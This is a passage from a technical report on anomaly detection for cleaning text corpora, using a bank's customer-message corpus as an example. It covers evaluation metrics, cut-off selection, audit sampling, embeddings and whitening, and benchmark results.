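AUROC, the chance that a random faulty document scores higher than a random valid one, shows how well a detector separates the two kinds in general. In McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, it appears in a form that makes its blind spot easy to see. Put the cut-off at the score of each faulty document in turn, note the false removal rate each time, and average:

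$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[F(t)\big]$$

where $t$ runs over the scores of the faulty documents. The contamination rate isn't in the formula. If the scores of faulty and valid messages follow two bell curves of equal width, the bank's filter has an AUROC of about 0.92, and it has the same AUROC at 1% contamination, where six out of seven removals are mistakes. A small false removal rate hardly lowers AUROC, but it applies to thousands of valid documents.

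Average precision goes down the list and calculates precision at the position of each faulty document:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{\text{faulty documents at or above position }e}{e}$$

If the set $E$ of positions that faulty documents occupy is $\{1, 3, 10\}$, the average precision is $(1/1+2/3+3/10)/3$, or 0.66. The measure is also called AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, although the two calculations can differ slightly. It indicates what share of the removed documents is likely to be faulty, averaged over all levels of recall. A random ordering scores about the contamination rate, which is 0.03 in the bank's corpus, whereas the baseline for AUROC is always 0.5. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, reports a simulation with few positive cases in which the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32.

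McDermott and colleagues show that average precision is not always a better measure than AUROC when errors are rare, contrary to a common view. Swapping a faulty document with the valid one just above it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the swap happens, whereas average precision rises more for swaps near the top of the list. Whether this emphasis on the top is desirable depends on the use. It usually is for a filter that deletes only the top of the list, so average precision suits the bank.

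Favouring the top of the ranking can make the ranking worse for some groups, though. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and one with 1%, and made small random changes to the ranking, keeping whichever change most improved the chosen measure. Optimizing AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while optimizing average precision improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. A bank that picks its detector by average precision could likewise end up with a poor ranking for customers whose messages are rarely faulty. Average precision is also an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and has few positive cases, as *Resolving power* (2023) points out.

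When a detector runs on one class at a time, it produces a separate ranked list for each class. Larson and colleagues calculate average precision for each list and take the mean, which gives mean average precision (MAP). MAP measures how well the detector ranks errors in a typical class, and a class with two errors counts as much as a class with fifty.

They also report recall within the top $k$% of the list, which is the share of all errors that a reader would find by checking only that much. The bank's recall within the top 5% is the 57% above. Recall can't reach 100% when $k$% is below the contamination rate. For example, the top 2% of the bank's list is 200 messages, so recall there can't be above 67%.

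### Ways to choose the cut-off

**A fixed share.** The bank could decide in advance to remove the top 5%. This is simple and makes the data loss predictable, but it would remove 5% of even a clean corpus. It also caps precision, because if the corpus has 300 faulty messages, removing 500 can't give a precision above 60%, and removing 1,000 can't give one above 30%.

If the cut-off is a score, the number of removals can vary with the corpus. Common cut-offs are the mean score plus three standard deviations, or the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) sets the threshold at a multiple of the mean score, removes everything above it, and repeats with a new mean. In the earlier example of eleven points on a line, with distance to the second-nearest neighbour as the score, the mean score is 1.9. A threshold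 of twice the mean is 3.8, and only the lone point at 12, which scores 7, is above it. Without that point, the mean falls to 1.4 and the threshold to 2.8. No other score is above 2, so the procedure stops.

Rules like these describe the scores and promise nothing about errors. A reference set allows a stronger statement. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, fit a detector on one part of a clean reference set and score the other part, which has $n$ documents. A new document $x$ with anomaly score $s(x)$ then gets

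$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the $x_i$ are the $n$ held-out reference documents. If the bank removes only documents with $p\le\alpha$, the chance of removing a valid one is at most $\alpha$, provided that valid documents come from the same distribution as the reference set. With 499 held-out messages and $\alpha=1\%$, the bank removes a message only if at most four reference messages score as high. It should lose no more than about 97 of its 9,700 valid messages.

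The guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, so a bank with an unlucky set can do worse. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds with a probability the user picks. The guarantee covers valid text as a whole, so all 97 lost messages could be rare valid ones, which would be a third of that group. The bank may instead prefer to limit the share of removed messages that are valid. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure for this, Benjamini–Hochberg, still works on average with these p-values, but it needs a big reference set. With 499 reference messages and a 10% limit, it would remove either none of the 10,000 messages or at least 200, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/500.

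In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found on nine datasets that errors in the reference set usually make the filter too cautious. These errors have high scores, so a new document has to score even higher to be removed. Deleting all the highest scorers from the reference set also deletes unusual valid documents, and the false removal rate can then exceed the promised limit. They recommend having a person label the highest scorers, perhaps 50 of them, and deleting only the real errors.

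One way to choose a cut-off is to plot the scores from low to high. They often rise slowly and then steeply, and the cut-off goes near the bend. For the eleven points, the sorted scores are six 1s, four 2s and a 7, so the bend is obvious. *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles* (2024) automates the search for the bend and puts the cut-off somewhat beyond it, because some normal points also score past the bend. The method works best when there is a clear gap between typical and unusual documents, which a text corpus may not have. A bend also shows only where documents start to be unusual, so in the bank's corpus the 180 rare valid messages fall beyond any sensible bend along with the football chat.

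One option is to remove a share of documents equal to the estimated contamination rate, such as the top 3% if an estimated 3% of the corpus is faulty. If the estimate is correct, the number of documents removed equals the number of faulty ones, so precision and recall are equal. Both are 100% only if the ranking is perfect.

In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) estimate the contamination rate, the share of anomalies in a dataset, without labels. They score each item with ten detectors, group the items by their scores, and order the groups from most to least anomalous. They then calculate the probability that the first group, the first two groups, and so on are all anomalies, and use the group sizes to get a range of likely contamination rates. On 22 datasets, none of which they describe as text, the estimate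 was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods.

That error is small compared with the alternatives but large for the bank, whose true rate is 3%. An error of that size in either direction would mean removing anywhere from 40 to 560 messages. Perini and colleagues also cap the estimate at 25% because they assume anomalies are rare, which rules out corpora like the banking dialogues that were 63% everyday chat. In a quarter of cases, their estimate gave a better F1 than the true rate did, because the detectors had ranked the items imperfectly.

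Reading a random sample is also a good way to estimate the contamination rate. If the bank reads 300 random messages and finds nine faulty ones, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1.6% to 5.6%. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) shows how to estimate the rate from labelled items that are not a random sample, by weighting them according to how common their scores are. This method assumes that the score determines whether an item is an anomaly, which is false when a valid message about an "ABA" and a garbled sentence have the same score.

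If a person reads down the ranking, as Larson and colleagues suggest, they can delete only the faulty messages and keep the rare valid ones. The cut-off then determines how many messages to read instead of how many to delete.

It is hard to decide when to stop checking a ranked list of suspect documents. People who screen papers for medical reviews have the same problem when they look for relevant studies in a ranked list. A popular rule is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant papers in a row. According to *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), this often misses many relevant papers or saves little reading. One reason is that such runs can occur by chance. If 5% of the remaining documents are faulty, 50 in a row will all be valid about 8% of the time.

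Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, compared several better stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. A rule that stops when the rate of new finds drops sharply found 91% of the relevant papers on average and left 75% of the list unread. A more cautious setting found all of them but left only 8% unread. Another rule draws papers at random until three are relevant, then goes down the ranked list until it has met all three. It found 99.9% of the relevant papers and left 49% of the list unread. To use this rule, the bank would have to read about 100 random messages to find three faulty ones. It should expect smaller savings after that, because the medical ranking was built to find relevant papers, while an anomaly detector gives high scores to rare valid text as well as errors.

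**Training models at several cut-offs.** A developer with enough computing power can skip the guesswork. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues did this for FineWeb2, a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe, their filters use simple statistics such as repeated words, so they are not anomaly detectors, but the problem of where to cut is the same. The researchers had cut-offs that worked for English and tried five ways of carrying them over to other languages:

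- keep the English values;
- put the cut-off the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English;
- remove the same share of documents as in English;
- remove exactly 10% of a reference corpus;
- scale the English value by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

Across 207 models trained on the filtered data, each on 29 billion tokens, in nine languages, no single rule was always best. Removing a tenth of the reference corpus worked best for one group of filters, matching the English share for a second, and counting standard deviations for a third. The best confidence threshold for language identification also varied a lot between languages. Arabic and Russian did best with a threshold above 0.8, and Swahili with one around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the data. Using one threshold for a whole corpus can therefore be much too strict for some groups in it.

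### Choosing a detector without labels

Measures such as average precision require the bank to know which documents are faulty. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, compared seven families of strategies for choosing a detector without that knowledge, using 297 combinations of detector and settings on 39 datasets. Some strategies use only one detector's output, for example by checking whether its high scores form a clearly separate group. Others pick the detector that agrees most with the rest.

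The three strategies designed for choosing a detector without labels did no better than choosing at random. Strategies based on agreement beat random choice, but only matched Isolation Forest with random settings, which takes far less work than training 297 models. Average precision was 0.34 for a random choice and 0.40 for Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest was only about as good as the 84th-best option on each dataset, so there was plenty of room to do better. These results are not a reason for the bank to choose Isolation Forest, which did no better than guessing in one of the text tests by You and colleagues. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) also concludes that label-free selection has provided limited benefit, and suggests picking a detector that did well on similar datasets.

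That suggestion looks practical for text. Xiao found that the results of detectors and embeddings across datasets are so regular that a few measurements are enough to predict the rest. A developer could therefore test a few combinations of detector and embedding and estimate the others.

*Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for sound recordings. Choosing a model by the spread of its scores on normal recordings beat random choice by 2.4 percentage points. The gain over random choice was 3.6 points when the model was chosen using real labelled anomalies from related sources, and some strategies that generated artificial anomalies did better still.

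The bank could do something similar by hiding messages from other classes in its reference set and picking the detector that ranks them highest. But a detector that finds most inserted errors may miss many real ones. With Larson and colleagues' single best embedding model, the top 10% of the list contained 80% of the errors they had inserted at a rate of 4%, but only 38% of the real errors in a set of messages they had checked by hand. A weighted average of word embeddings also beat a plain average on inserted errors but did worse on real ones. A small set of real errors is therefore probably more useful than a large set of artificial ones.

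### Auditing what was removed and what was kept

For a real corpus, the bank would have to estimate the table at the start of this section from two random samples. A sample of the removed messages gives precision and shows what kinds of valid text are being lost. A sample of the kept messages shows how many faults the filter missed, which is needed to calculate recall.

The first sample can be small. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $w$, at 95% confidence, the number of documents to read is roughly

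$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

A person who reads 100 removed messages can estimate the filter's precision of 34% to within about 9 percentage points. About 36 of the 100 would be rare but valid messages, so the reader would notice straight away that the filter is removing them.

The second sample has to be much bigger, because only 130 of the 9,500 kept messages, or 1.4%, are faults. A sample of 100 has a 25% chance of containing none of them, which would give an estimated recall of 100% when the true recall is 57%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this upward bias in small samples. A sample with no faults still limits how high the fault rate could be. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in $n$ cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate goes from 0 to $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for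 samples of more than 30. If all 100 sampled messages are clean, the rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 285 missed faults and a recall of 37%.

If the bank checked 1,000 kept messages, it would find about 14 faults, which puts the number of missed faults between roughly 80 and 220 and recall between 43% and 68%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) explain in *Needle in a Haystack* why measuring recall requires reading so many documents. Only faulty documents provide information about recall, so the required sample size is inversely proportional to the contamination rate. To measure recall to within 10 points, the bank needs about 94 faulty messages, which means reading about 3,100 messages in a simple random sample of the corpus.

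A bank that only wants to know whether recall is high enough can use the test in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, which randomly samples the unread documents and calculates how likely the result would be if recall were below the target. If the target is 80% and the bank has found 170 faults, it can have missed at most 42. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to read about 640 kept messages without finding a fault, but it would find about nine.

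Stratified sampling reduces the work. The bank divides the list into bands by score, samples each one separately, and weights its results by its size. It should read the most messages from bands where faulty and valid messages are mixed, because a band that is nearly all valid or nearly all faulty needs little reading. A poor detector makes this less efficient, but *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that it can't bias the estimate, since a person still makes each final judgement. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tried the method on notes from interviews with firms, to check how well a model found the paragraphs about wages. Reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

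The reader shouldn't know which pile a message came from, because someone who knows a message was removed is likely to look for something wrong with it. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), native speakers judged 100 documents from each of three corpora, in random order and without knowing the source. The bank can shuffle its removed and kept samples in the same way, and ask the reader to label each message as one of the four kinds in the table instead of just "good" or "bad".

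The speed and accuracy of an audit also depend on whether its readers know the language. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of multilingual web data, reports that a native speaker needed less than two minutes for 100 well-formed English sentences, while people who didn't know a language could need up to two hours. A reader who doesn't know Scots may well mark a valid Scots message as garbled, repeating the filter's mistake.

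### Training a model, with a random-removal control

A filter can have good precision and recall and still not help, because the model may perform well enough despite the errors. Downstream performance, meaning how well a model trained on the filtered corpus does its job, measures the benefit directly. The comparison should include a model trained on the full corpus, one trained on the filtered corpus, and, as a control, one trained after removing the same amount of text at random.

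If the filtered model does better than the full one, the filter may have removed harmful messages, or a smaller corpus may have happened to suit the training settings. If it does worse, the filter may have removed useful messages, or the model may have needed more data. The control separates these explanations because it loses the same number of messages at random. Deleting 500 of the bank's messages at random would remove, on average, 10 off-topic, 5 mislabelled, 15 rare valid and 470 ordinary ones. The gap between the control and the full model shows the effect of size alone, and the gap between the filtered model and the control shows the effect of the filter's selection.

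Some details decide whether the comparison is fair:

- If the filter removes more from some classes than from others, the control should remove the same number from each class. Otherwise it also measures a change in the balance of classes.
- Each version needs several training runs, and the control needs a new random draw each time, because a small difference between two single runs may be luck.
- All the models should take the same test, which a person has checked and the filter hasn't touched (unlike the test in Ying and Thomas's experiment).

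Web-scale developers often control for corpus size in another way, by training each model on the same number of tokens. Penedo and colleagues did this to test individual filters, comparing identical models of 1.46 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Since the unfiltered corpus is far larger than the training run needs, the unfiltered model in effect trains on a random subset of equal size. This method does not work when the filtered corpus is too small to supply the tokens without much repetition, as is usual for a bank with 10,000 messages.

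The bank could train a fourth model to measure the effect of the false removals. It would read the 500 messages, delete only the 170 faulty ones and train the model on the remaining 9,830. If this model beats the filtered one, the 330 valid messages were worth keeping.

The bank should report test results separately for rare valid messages, for the same reason that it should split the false removal rate. A random sample of 1,000 valid messages has about 31 rare ones. If the full model answers 80% of those correctly and the filtered model 50%, the filtered model gets about nine fewer right, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A gain of one point on the ordinary messages would offset that loss in the overall figure.

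## Which numerical representation of the text to use

A detector can use only the differences between documents that their numerical representation preserves. "I've lost my card" and "Did anyone catch the match last night?" have different subjects, but both are short English sentences with ordinary punctuation, so a detector that receives only length and punctuation cannot separate them by subject. The usual representations are word counts, surface statistics and embeddings, and each one loses information needed to detect some faults.

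### Word counts

A word-count representation has one coordinate for every word in the corpus's vocabulary. A document's value on that coordinate depends on how often the document contains the word. The usual weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives more weight to words that few documents contain:

$$w(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of documents that contain $t$. Suppose that 3,000 of the bank's 10,000 messages contain "card" and five contain "ABA". One occurrence of "card" then has a weight of 1.2, and one of "ABA" has a weight of 7.6.

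This weighting makes gibberish and foreign-language text stand out, because their words are rare in the corpus. Football chat stands out too if it uses words that customers seldom write. But the weighting also raises the score of a valid message that contains one rare word, and dialect spelling produces many rare words. Word counts ignore meaning and order. "What is the correct ABA?" and "I need my routing number" have similar meanings but no words in common, and scrambling a sentence leaves its counts unchanged. However, word counts need no language model, and a reader can see which words made a score high.

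### Surface statistics

Surface statistics describe the form of a text, such as its length, the share of lines that repeat, and the share of characters that are symbols or digits. DCAD-2000, a multilingual web corpus, uses eight of them. A page of navigation links has many short, repeated lines, and text with broken character encoding has far too many symbols. Each of these faults produces an extreme value in a single statistic, so surface statistics suit Isolation Forest much better than embeddings do.

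Fluent off-topic articles and mislabelled messages look normal on all of these measures. Poems, tables and lists of addresses can look odd even when they are good data. The statistics also vary between languages (Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, for instance), so a normal value in one language can be extreme in another.

### Embeddings

Most language models produce a list of numbers for each token. Pooling then turns these lists into one embedding for the document, for example by averaging them or by taking the final token's list. The embedding of the question about an ABA should be closer to those of other questions about routing numbers than to those of football chat.

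Embeddings are less useful for detecting faults that don't change a text's subject, such as a false claim about bank fees. A banking page cluttered with menus may still have an embedding close to that of a clean banking page. A multilingual model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so text in the wrong language can go undetected. Models also have an input limit (512 tokens for BERT, a language model from 2018), and junk beyond it doesn't affect the embedding.

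| Fault | Word counts | Surface statistics | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text on the wrong subject | Often, through unfamiliar words | No | Usually |
| Text in the wrong language | Yes | Mainly if the script differs | Not always, if the model is multilingual |
| Repeated menus, broken characters | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Words in scrambled order | No | No | Often |
| Wrong label, checked class by class | If the classes differ in vocabulary | Rarely | If the classes differ in meaning |
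| False or abusive text on the right subject | Only through particular words | No | Rarely |

### What three benchmarks measured

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is another large comparison, alongside Xiao's *Text-ADBench* and *TAD-Bench*. All three take existing datasets, treat some classes as anomalies, and measure how well a detector ranks texts from those classes above the rest. They differ in what the detector learns from.

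| Benchmark | Datasets | Share of anomalies | Data for fitting the detector | Embeddings | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | 12 | 12% to 63% of the test set | Normal text only | 33 | 10, plus 2 built for text |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 3% to 6% of the dataset | Normal text only | 2 | 8, plus 3 built for text |
| *TAD-Bench* | 6 | 3% to 5% of the dataset | Everything, anomalies included | 8 | 8 |

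Xiao's 33 embeddings range from GloVe, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and include three commercial models from OpenAI. With the nearest-neighbour detector, AUROC averaged over the twelve datasets was 67.6% for GloVe, 69.8% for BERT and 77.7% across all 33 embeddings. Using the best embedding for each dataset raised the average to 90.7%, but this isn't achievable in practice because finding the best embedding requires labels.

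When each detector had its best embedding, the one-class SVM reached 89.7%, an autoencoder 89.5%, LOF 88.2% and Deep SVDD 85.0%, all behind nearest neighbours. Xiao's finding against deep detectors is based on these figures. If the results are averaged over all embeddings instead, the autoencoder comes first, with 78.9% against 78.3% for LOF. The finding still holds, because a lead of 0.6 points hardly justifies training a neural network.

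The benchmark's other main claim, that embedding quality largely determines the result, holds only among the better detectors, which finish within a few points of one another. Isolation Forest averaged only 68.0%, and ECOD, which scores how far out a document lies on each coordinate separately, averaged 63.1%. Choosing either of these lowered performance about as much as using an embedding from the previous decade.

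A large model isn't enough for a good embedding either. Xiao tested three versions of LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. One version, with extra training only in predicting missing words, scored 60.7% averaged over datasets and detectors, with the final token as the embedding. That is below GloVe's 66.1%. Another version also had contrastive training, which moves texts of related meaning closer together and unrelated texts further apart, and it scored 80.8%.

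The kind of anomaly made an even bigger difference. Nearest neighbours averaged 84% to 95% at separating one kind of encyclopaedia entry from four others, but only 57% at finding negative film reviews among positive ones. Some differences of subject were also hard to detect. The average was 56% with psychology abstracts as the normal text and six other sciences as anomalies, and 59% with 19 internet discussion groups as the normal text and a classified adverts group as the anomaly. The normal text from the 19 groups is itself a mixture, which Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Topic Short-Text Corpora*, describe as particularly challenging. A bank corpus with 77 kinds of request is also a mixture.

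Xiao also gave two chat models 100 normal texts and had them score new ones directly, without embeddings. On short film-review sentences, one model reached 82% at telling negative from positive, while no embedding method passed 56%. But across all twelve datasets, that model averaged 56%, compared with 81% for the best embedding method. The chat models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do much better, at a higher cost per document.

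Li and colleagues found a similar gap between old and new embeddings. Their best detector, LUNAR, is a neural network that learns from a document's distances to its neighbours. On news articles it scored 92% with an OpenAI embedding and 77% with BERT, and on restaurant and shop reviews it scored 95% and 65% respectively. LUNAR came first on five of the eight datasets, which seems to contradict Xiao. But the comparison did not include the plain nearest-neighbour detector, so we can't tell how much the network added.

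The OpenAI embedding has 3,072 dimensions and BERT's has 768. The extra dimensions seem to explain only part of the improvement, although Li and colleagues credit them for it. When they compressed the OpenAI embeddings to 768 dimensions, LUNAR's score on the news articles fell from 90.7% to 89.0%, still well above BERT's 79.0%. LOF's score fell further, from 89.6% to 79.8%.

On spam text messages, embeddings did worse than a detector that works directly on the words. DATE, which does this, scored 94%, while LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings scored 72%. Spam messages are full of phone numbers, codes and urgent phrases, so their form marks them as spam as much as their subject does. Li and colleagues had already removed web links and some special characters from every text, so surface statistics might have done better on the originals.

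*TAD-Bench* left its texts unaltered and, more importantly, fitted each detector on data that still contained the anomalies, as someone cleaning a corpus would. On email spam, MiniLM, a small and cheap embedding model, reached 96%, the same as OpenAI's largest. Scores reached 95% on fake news about COVID-19 but no higher than 64% on hate speech. On a collection of offensive tweets, scores were close to guessing, and because the collection contains only 21 anomalies, chance alone could move a score by about 13 points in either direction.

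Nearest neighbours, though robust overall, failed badly on spam text messages. With the same OpenAI embedding, it scored 32% and ECOD scored 88%. A score of 32% is well below chance, meaning that the detector usually rated spam as more normal than genuine messages. The likely cause is masking, since spam forms compact clusters in *TAD-Bench*'s plots. The choice of detector can therefore matter more than the embedding when the detector is fitted on a corpus that contains errors. Xiao fitted detectors on clean text, so that design could not have revealed this.

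### Anisotropy

Text embeddings tend to crowd into a few directions instead of spreading evenly, a property called *anisotropy*. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) describes them as concentrated in a narrow cone, with one dominant axis carrying most of the variance. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) measured the effect in four Turkish language models by comparing random pairs of sentences. The average cosine similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, whereas it would be about 0 if the embeddings pointed in all directions equally.

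An invented example with two coordinates shows how a shared offset can harm a detector. Suppose a typical bank message is at (10, 1) and a typical football message is at (10, −1), so that only the second coordinate carries the subject. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, although their subjects are unrelated. Subtracting the mean of the first coordinate, 10, from that coordinate in both messages lowers the similarity to −1. The straight-line distance is 2 before and after, so a shared offset harms only detectors that use cosine similarity.

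Uneven spread also harms detectors that use straight-line distance. Suppose the first coordinate varies between messages with a standard deviation of 5, for reasons unrelated to their subject. Two bank messages at (5, 1) and (15, 1) are then 10 apart, while the football message is 2 away from a bank message with the same first coordinate. The anomaly scores therefore mostly reflect the first coordinate.

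A common remedy is whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$x'=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean embedding, the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the embeddings vary independently, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. In the example, whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If 2% of the messages are football chat, the standard deviation of the second coordinate is 0.28. After whitening, the two bank messages are 2 apart and the football message is 7.1 from its bank counterpart, so the detector finds it.

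The result depends on the corpus, though. If 63% of the messages are chat, as in the banking dialogues, the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.97, and the football message is only 2.1 away, hardly more than the distance between the two bank messages. Whitening also lengthens rare directions whether or not the text is faulty, so it can move rare valid text far from the rest. If three messages in 10,000 were about credit scores and differed from the rest by 2 on a coordinate of their own, whitening would move them 58 units away.

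In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) found that embedding models trained for similarity have a geometry that suits standard anomaly detectors better, which may help to explain the gap between the LLaMA-2 versions. A simple adjustment of the embeddings to fit the detectors' assumptions can significantly improve detection further. Most of their experiments use classification tasks from MTEB, a standard test collection for embedding models, converted into anomaly detection tasks.

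Results on other tasks are mixed. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes gains in document search from whitening and from normalising flows, networks that reshape the embeddings into a smoother distribution. It also describes a test in which extra training to spread out the embeddings did not consistently improve performance on standard language tasks. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* mentions an argument that some anisotropy is useful because it preserves clusters. Someone cleaning a corpus could therefore run the detector with and without whitening on a few hundred messages that somebody has read, and keep whichever version works better.

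Another approach is to combine several embedding models. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) attributes the limits of existing methods partly to their reliance on one model, and trains a network to reconstruct normal text from the embeddings of several at once. A simpler way to complement embeddings is to use surface statistics, which can filter out broken text before the embedding model runs.

### Benchmarks made from labelled classes

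Most of the anomalies in these benchmarks are valid documents. Li and colleagues treat world news as anomalous among sport, business and technology stories, food articles as anomalous among other news, and negative film reviews as anomalous among positive ones. They then delete most of the anomalous class to make it rare. The few documents that remain are close to this report's definition of a rare valid document. If the bank built such a benchmark from its own messages, it might use the three credit-score requests as the anomalies. A detector would then get a perfect score for ranking messages that the bank needs as the most anomalous.

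The labels can be doubtful too. One of the representative anomalies Li and colleagues print is a report that US stocks would probably open slightly higher. It counts as an anomaly because it is labelled world news, although business news is one of the normal classes. A detector that rates the story as normal is penalised for a reasonable judgement.

Pantin and Marsala note that researchers often contaminate a corpus artificially because dedicated datasets are lacking. Breidenstein and Labeau (2024), in *Using Locally Learnt Word Representations for better Textual Anomaly Detection*, observe that most methods for text in practice do out-of-domain detection on existing classification tasks, meaning that they look for text from another subject area. This is a fair test of finding football chat in a bank corpus, but a poor test of finding garbled sentences, half-empty pages and inconsistent labels.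 Larson and colleagues found a gap between inserted and real errors, which suggests that the difference matters.

Two of the benchmarks also assume that clean text is available for fitting the detector. PyOD's *Layer 1*, a guide to a Python library that joins an embedding model to any of its detectors, cites Li and colleagues in support of this approach and says the training data should represent normal text. Fitting the tool on an uncleaned corpus is closer to the conditions of *TAD-Bench* and may give the 32% reported there.

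The proportions of anomalies in these tests are also artificial. Anomalies make up 3.9% of Li and colleagues' news dataset but about 12% of its test set, which includes all the anomalies and only 30% of the normal articles. LUNAR's average precision of 69% on that test would be lower on a corpus with 3% anomalies, like the bank's. In Xiao's film-review test, 63% of the texts count as anomalies.

None of the three benchmarks involves training a model on the filtered text, so they are mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist. The bank could reasonably start with two or three embedding models trained for similarity, pair each with nearest neighbours, LOF and a one-class SVM, and compare the combinations on real errors from its own messages. It should count rare valid messages as normal to avoid repeating the benchmarks' mistake.

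## Removing off-topic documents

The best way to remove off-topic documents depends on what information is available about the corpus beforehand. A bank filtering customer messages, for example, may have only the uncleaned messages, or it may also have a reference set, a list of the subjects its customers write about, or some messages already marked as off-topic.

### With only the uncleaned corpus

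If the bank has no other information, it has to fit a detector on the corpus it wants to clean. It should first remove duplicates and read 100 random messages, because this approach works only if most of the corpus is wanted text. About two of the 100 would be off-topic in the invented corpus, and about 63 in the banking dialogues. If few of the 100 are off-topic, the bank can run the detector, read its ranked list from the top and delete the messages that are off-topic.

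*Out-of-Category Document Identification Using Target-Category Names as Weak Supervision* (Lee, Hyun and colleagues, 2021) describes the two main ways anomaly detectors fail at removing off-topic documents. They flag valid documents on minor subjects, because those documents differ from most of the corpus. They also miss off-topic documents when there are many of them, because these make one another look normal (masking).

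Lee and colleagues tested detectors on 13,194 *New York Times* articles and 172,498 research paper abstracts. They first counted all the corpus's regular subjects as wanted, which left fewer than 2% of the documents off-topic. They then counted only some sections as wanted, making everything else off-topic. The table shows AUROC, where random guessing gives 50%. "Average distance" scores a document by its average cosine distance from all the others. The last column is OOCD, Lee and colleagues' own method, which also receives the names of the wanted subjects.

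| Wanted subjects | Off-topic share | Average distance | LOF | CVDD | OOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: all 26 subjects | 0.9% | 87% | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| News: sports, politics | 24% | 79% | 51% | 58% | 93% |
| News: science, business, arts | 77% | 22% | 56% | 44% | 94% |
| Abstracts: all 34 subjects | 1.9% | 75% | 73% | 63% | 85% |
| Abstracts: maths, computer science | 18% | 46% | 50% | 61% | 81% |
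| Abstracts: computer science, physics | 70% | 16% | 55% | 43% | 79% |

When science, business and arts were the wanted sections, average distance scored 22%, meaning it gave an off-topic article a higher anomaly score than a wanted one only about one time in five. Deleting the highest-scoring articles would therefore have removed mostly wanted ones. No detector could do this task from the corpus alone, since nothing in the articles shows that sport is unwanted.

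Some rankings were badly wrong even when only 0.9% of the articles were off-topic. LOF placed a report of a spacewalk among the 10% most unusual articles, although it belonged to a valid but small subject, "cosmos". LOF also ranked a mathematics abstract planted among the news as more normal than 97% of the corpus.

#### Distant and neighbouring subjects

Off-topic text is harder to find when its subject is close to the wanted one. Pantin and Marsala arrange subjects in a hierarchy to distinguish two kinds of anomaly. An independent anomaly has a different parent subject, like football chat in a bank's file. A contextual anomaly has the same parent subject but belongs to a different branch, like a question about a mortgage in a file meant only for questions about cards.

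They mixed 10% of one kind or the other into several text corpora and fitted detectors on the contaminated data. Their own detector, RoSAE, combines 20 autoencoders, each with some connections removed at random, and takes the median of their scores. These are the AUROC figures for RoSAE and a one-class SVM:

| Corpus | SVM, independent | SVM, contextual | RoSAE, independent | RoSAE, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
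| 20 Newsgroups | 88% | 68% | 91% | 72% |
| Reuters news | 85% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| DBpedia | 96% | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Web of Science | 88% | 89% | 94% | 92% |

The gap is about 20 points on the newsgroups but close to zero on Web of Science, a set of research abstracts, so it depends heavily on how distinct the neighbouring subjects are. On the newsgroups, RoSAE's average precision for contextual anomalies was only 33%, where random ordering would give about 10%. Pantin and Marsala acknowledge that all the contamination was artificial.

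#### Asking a language model for the odd ones out

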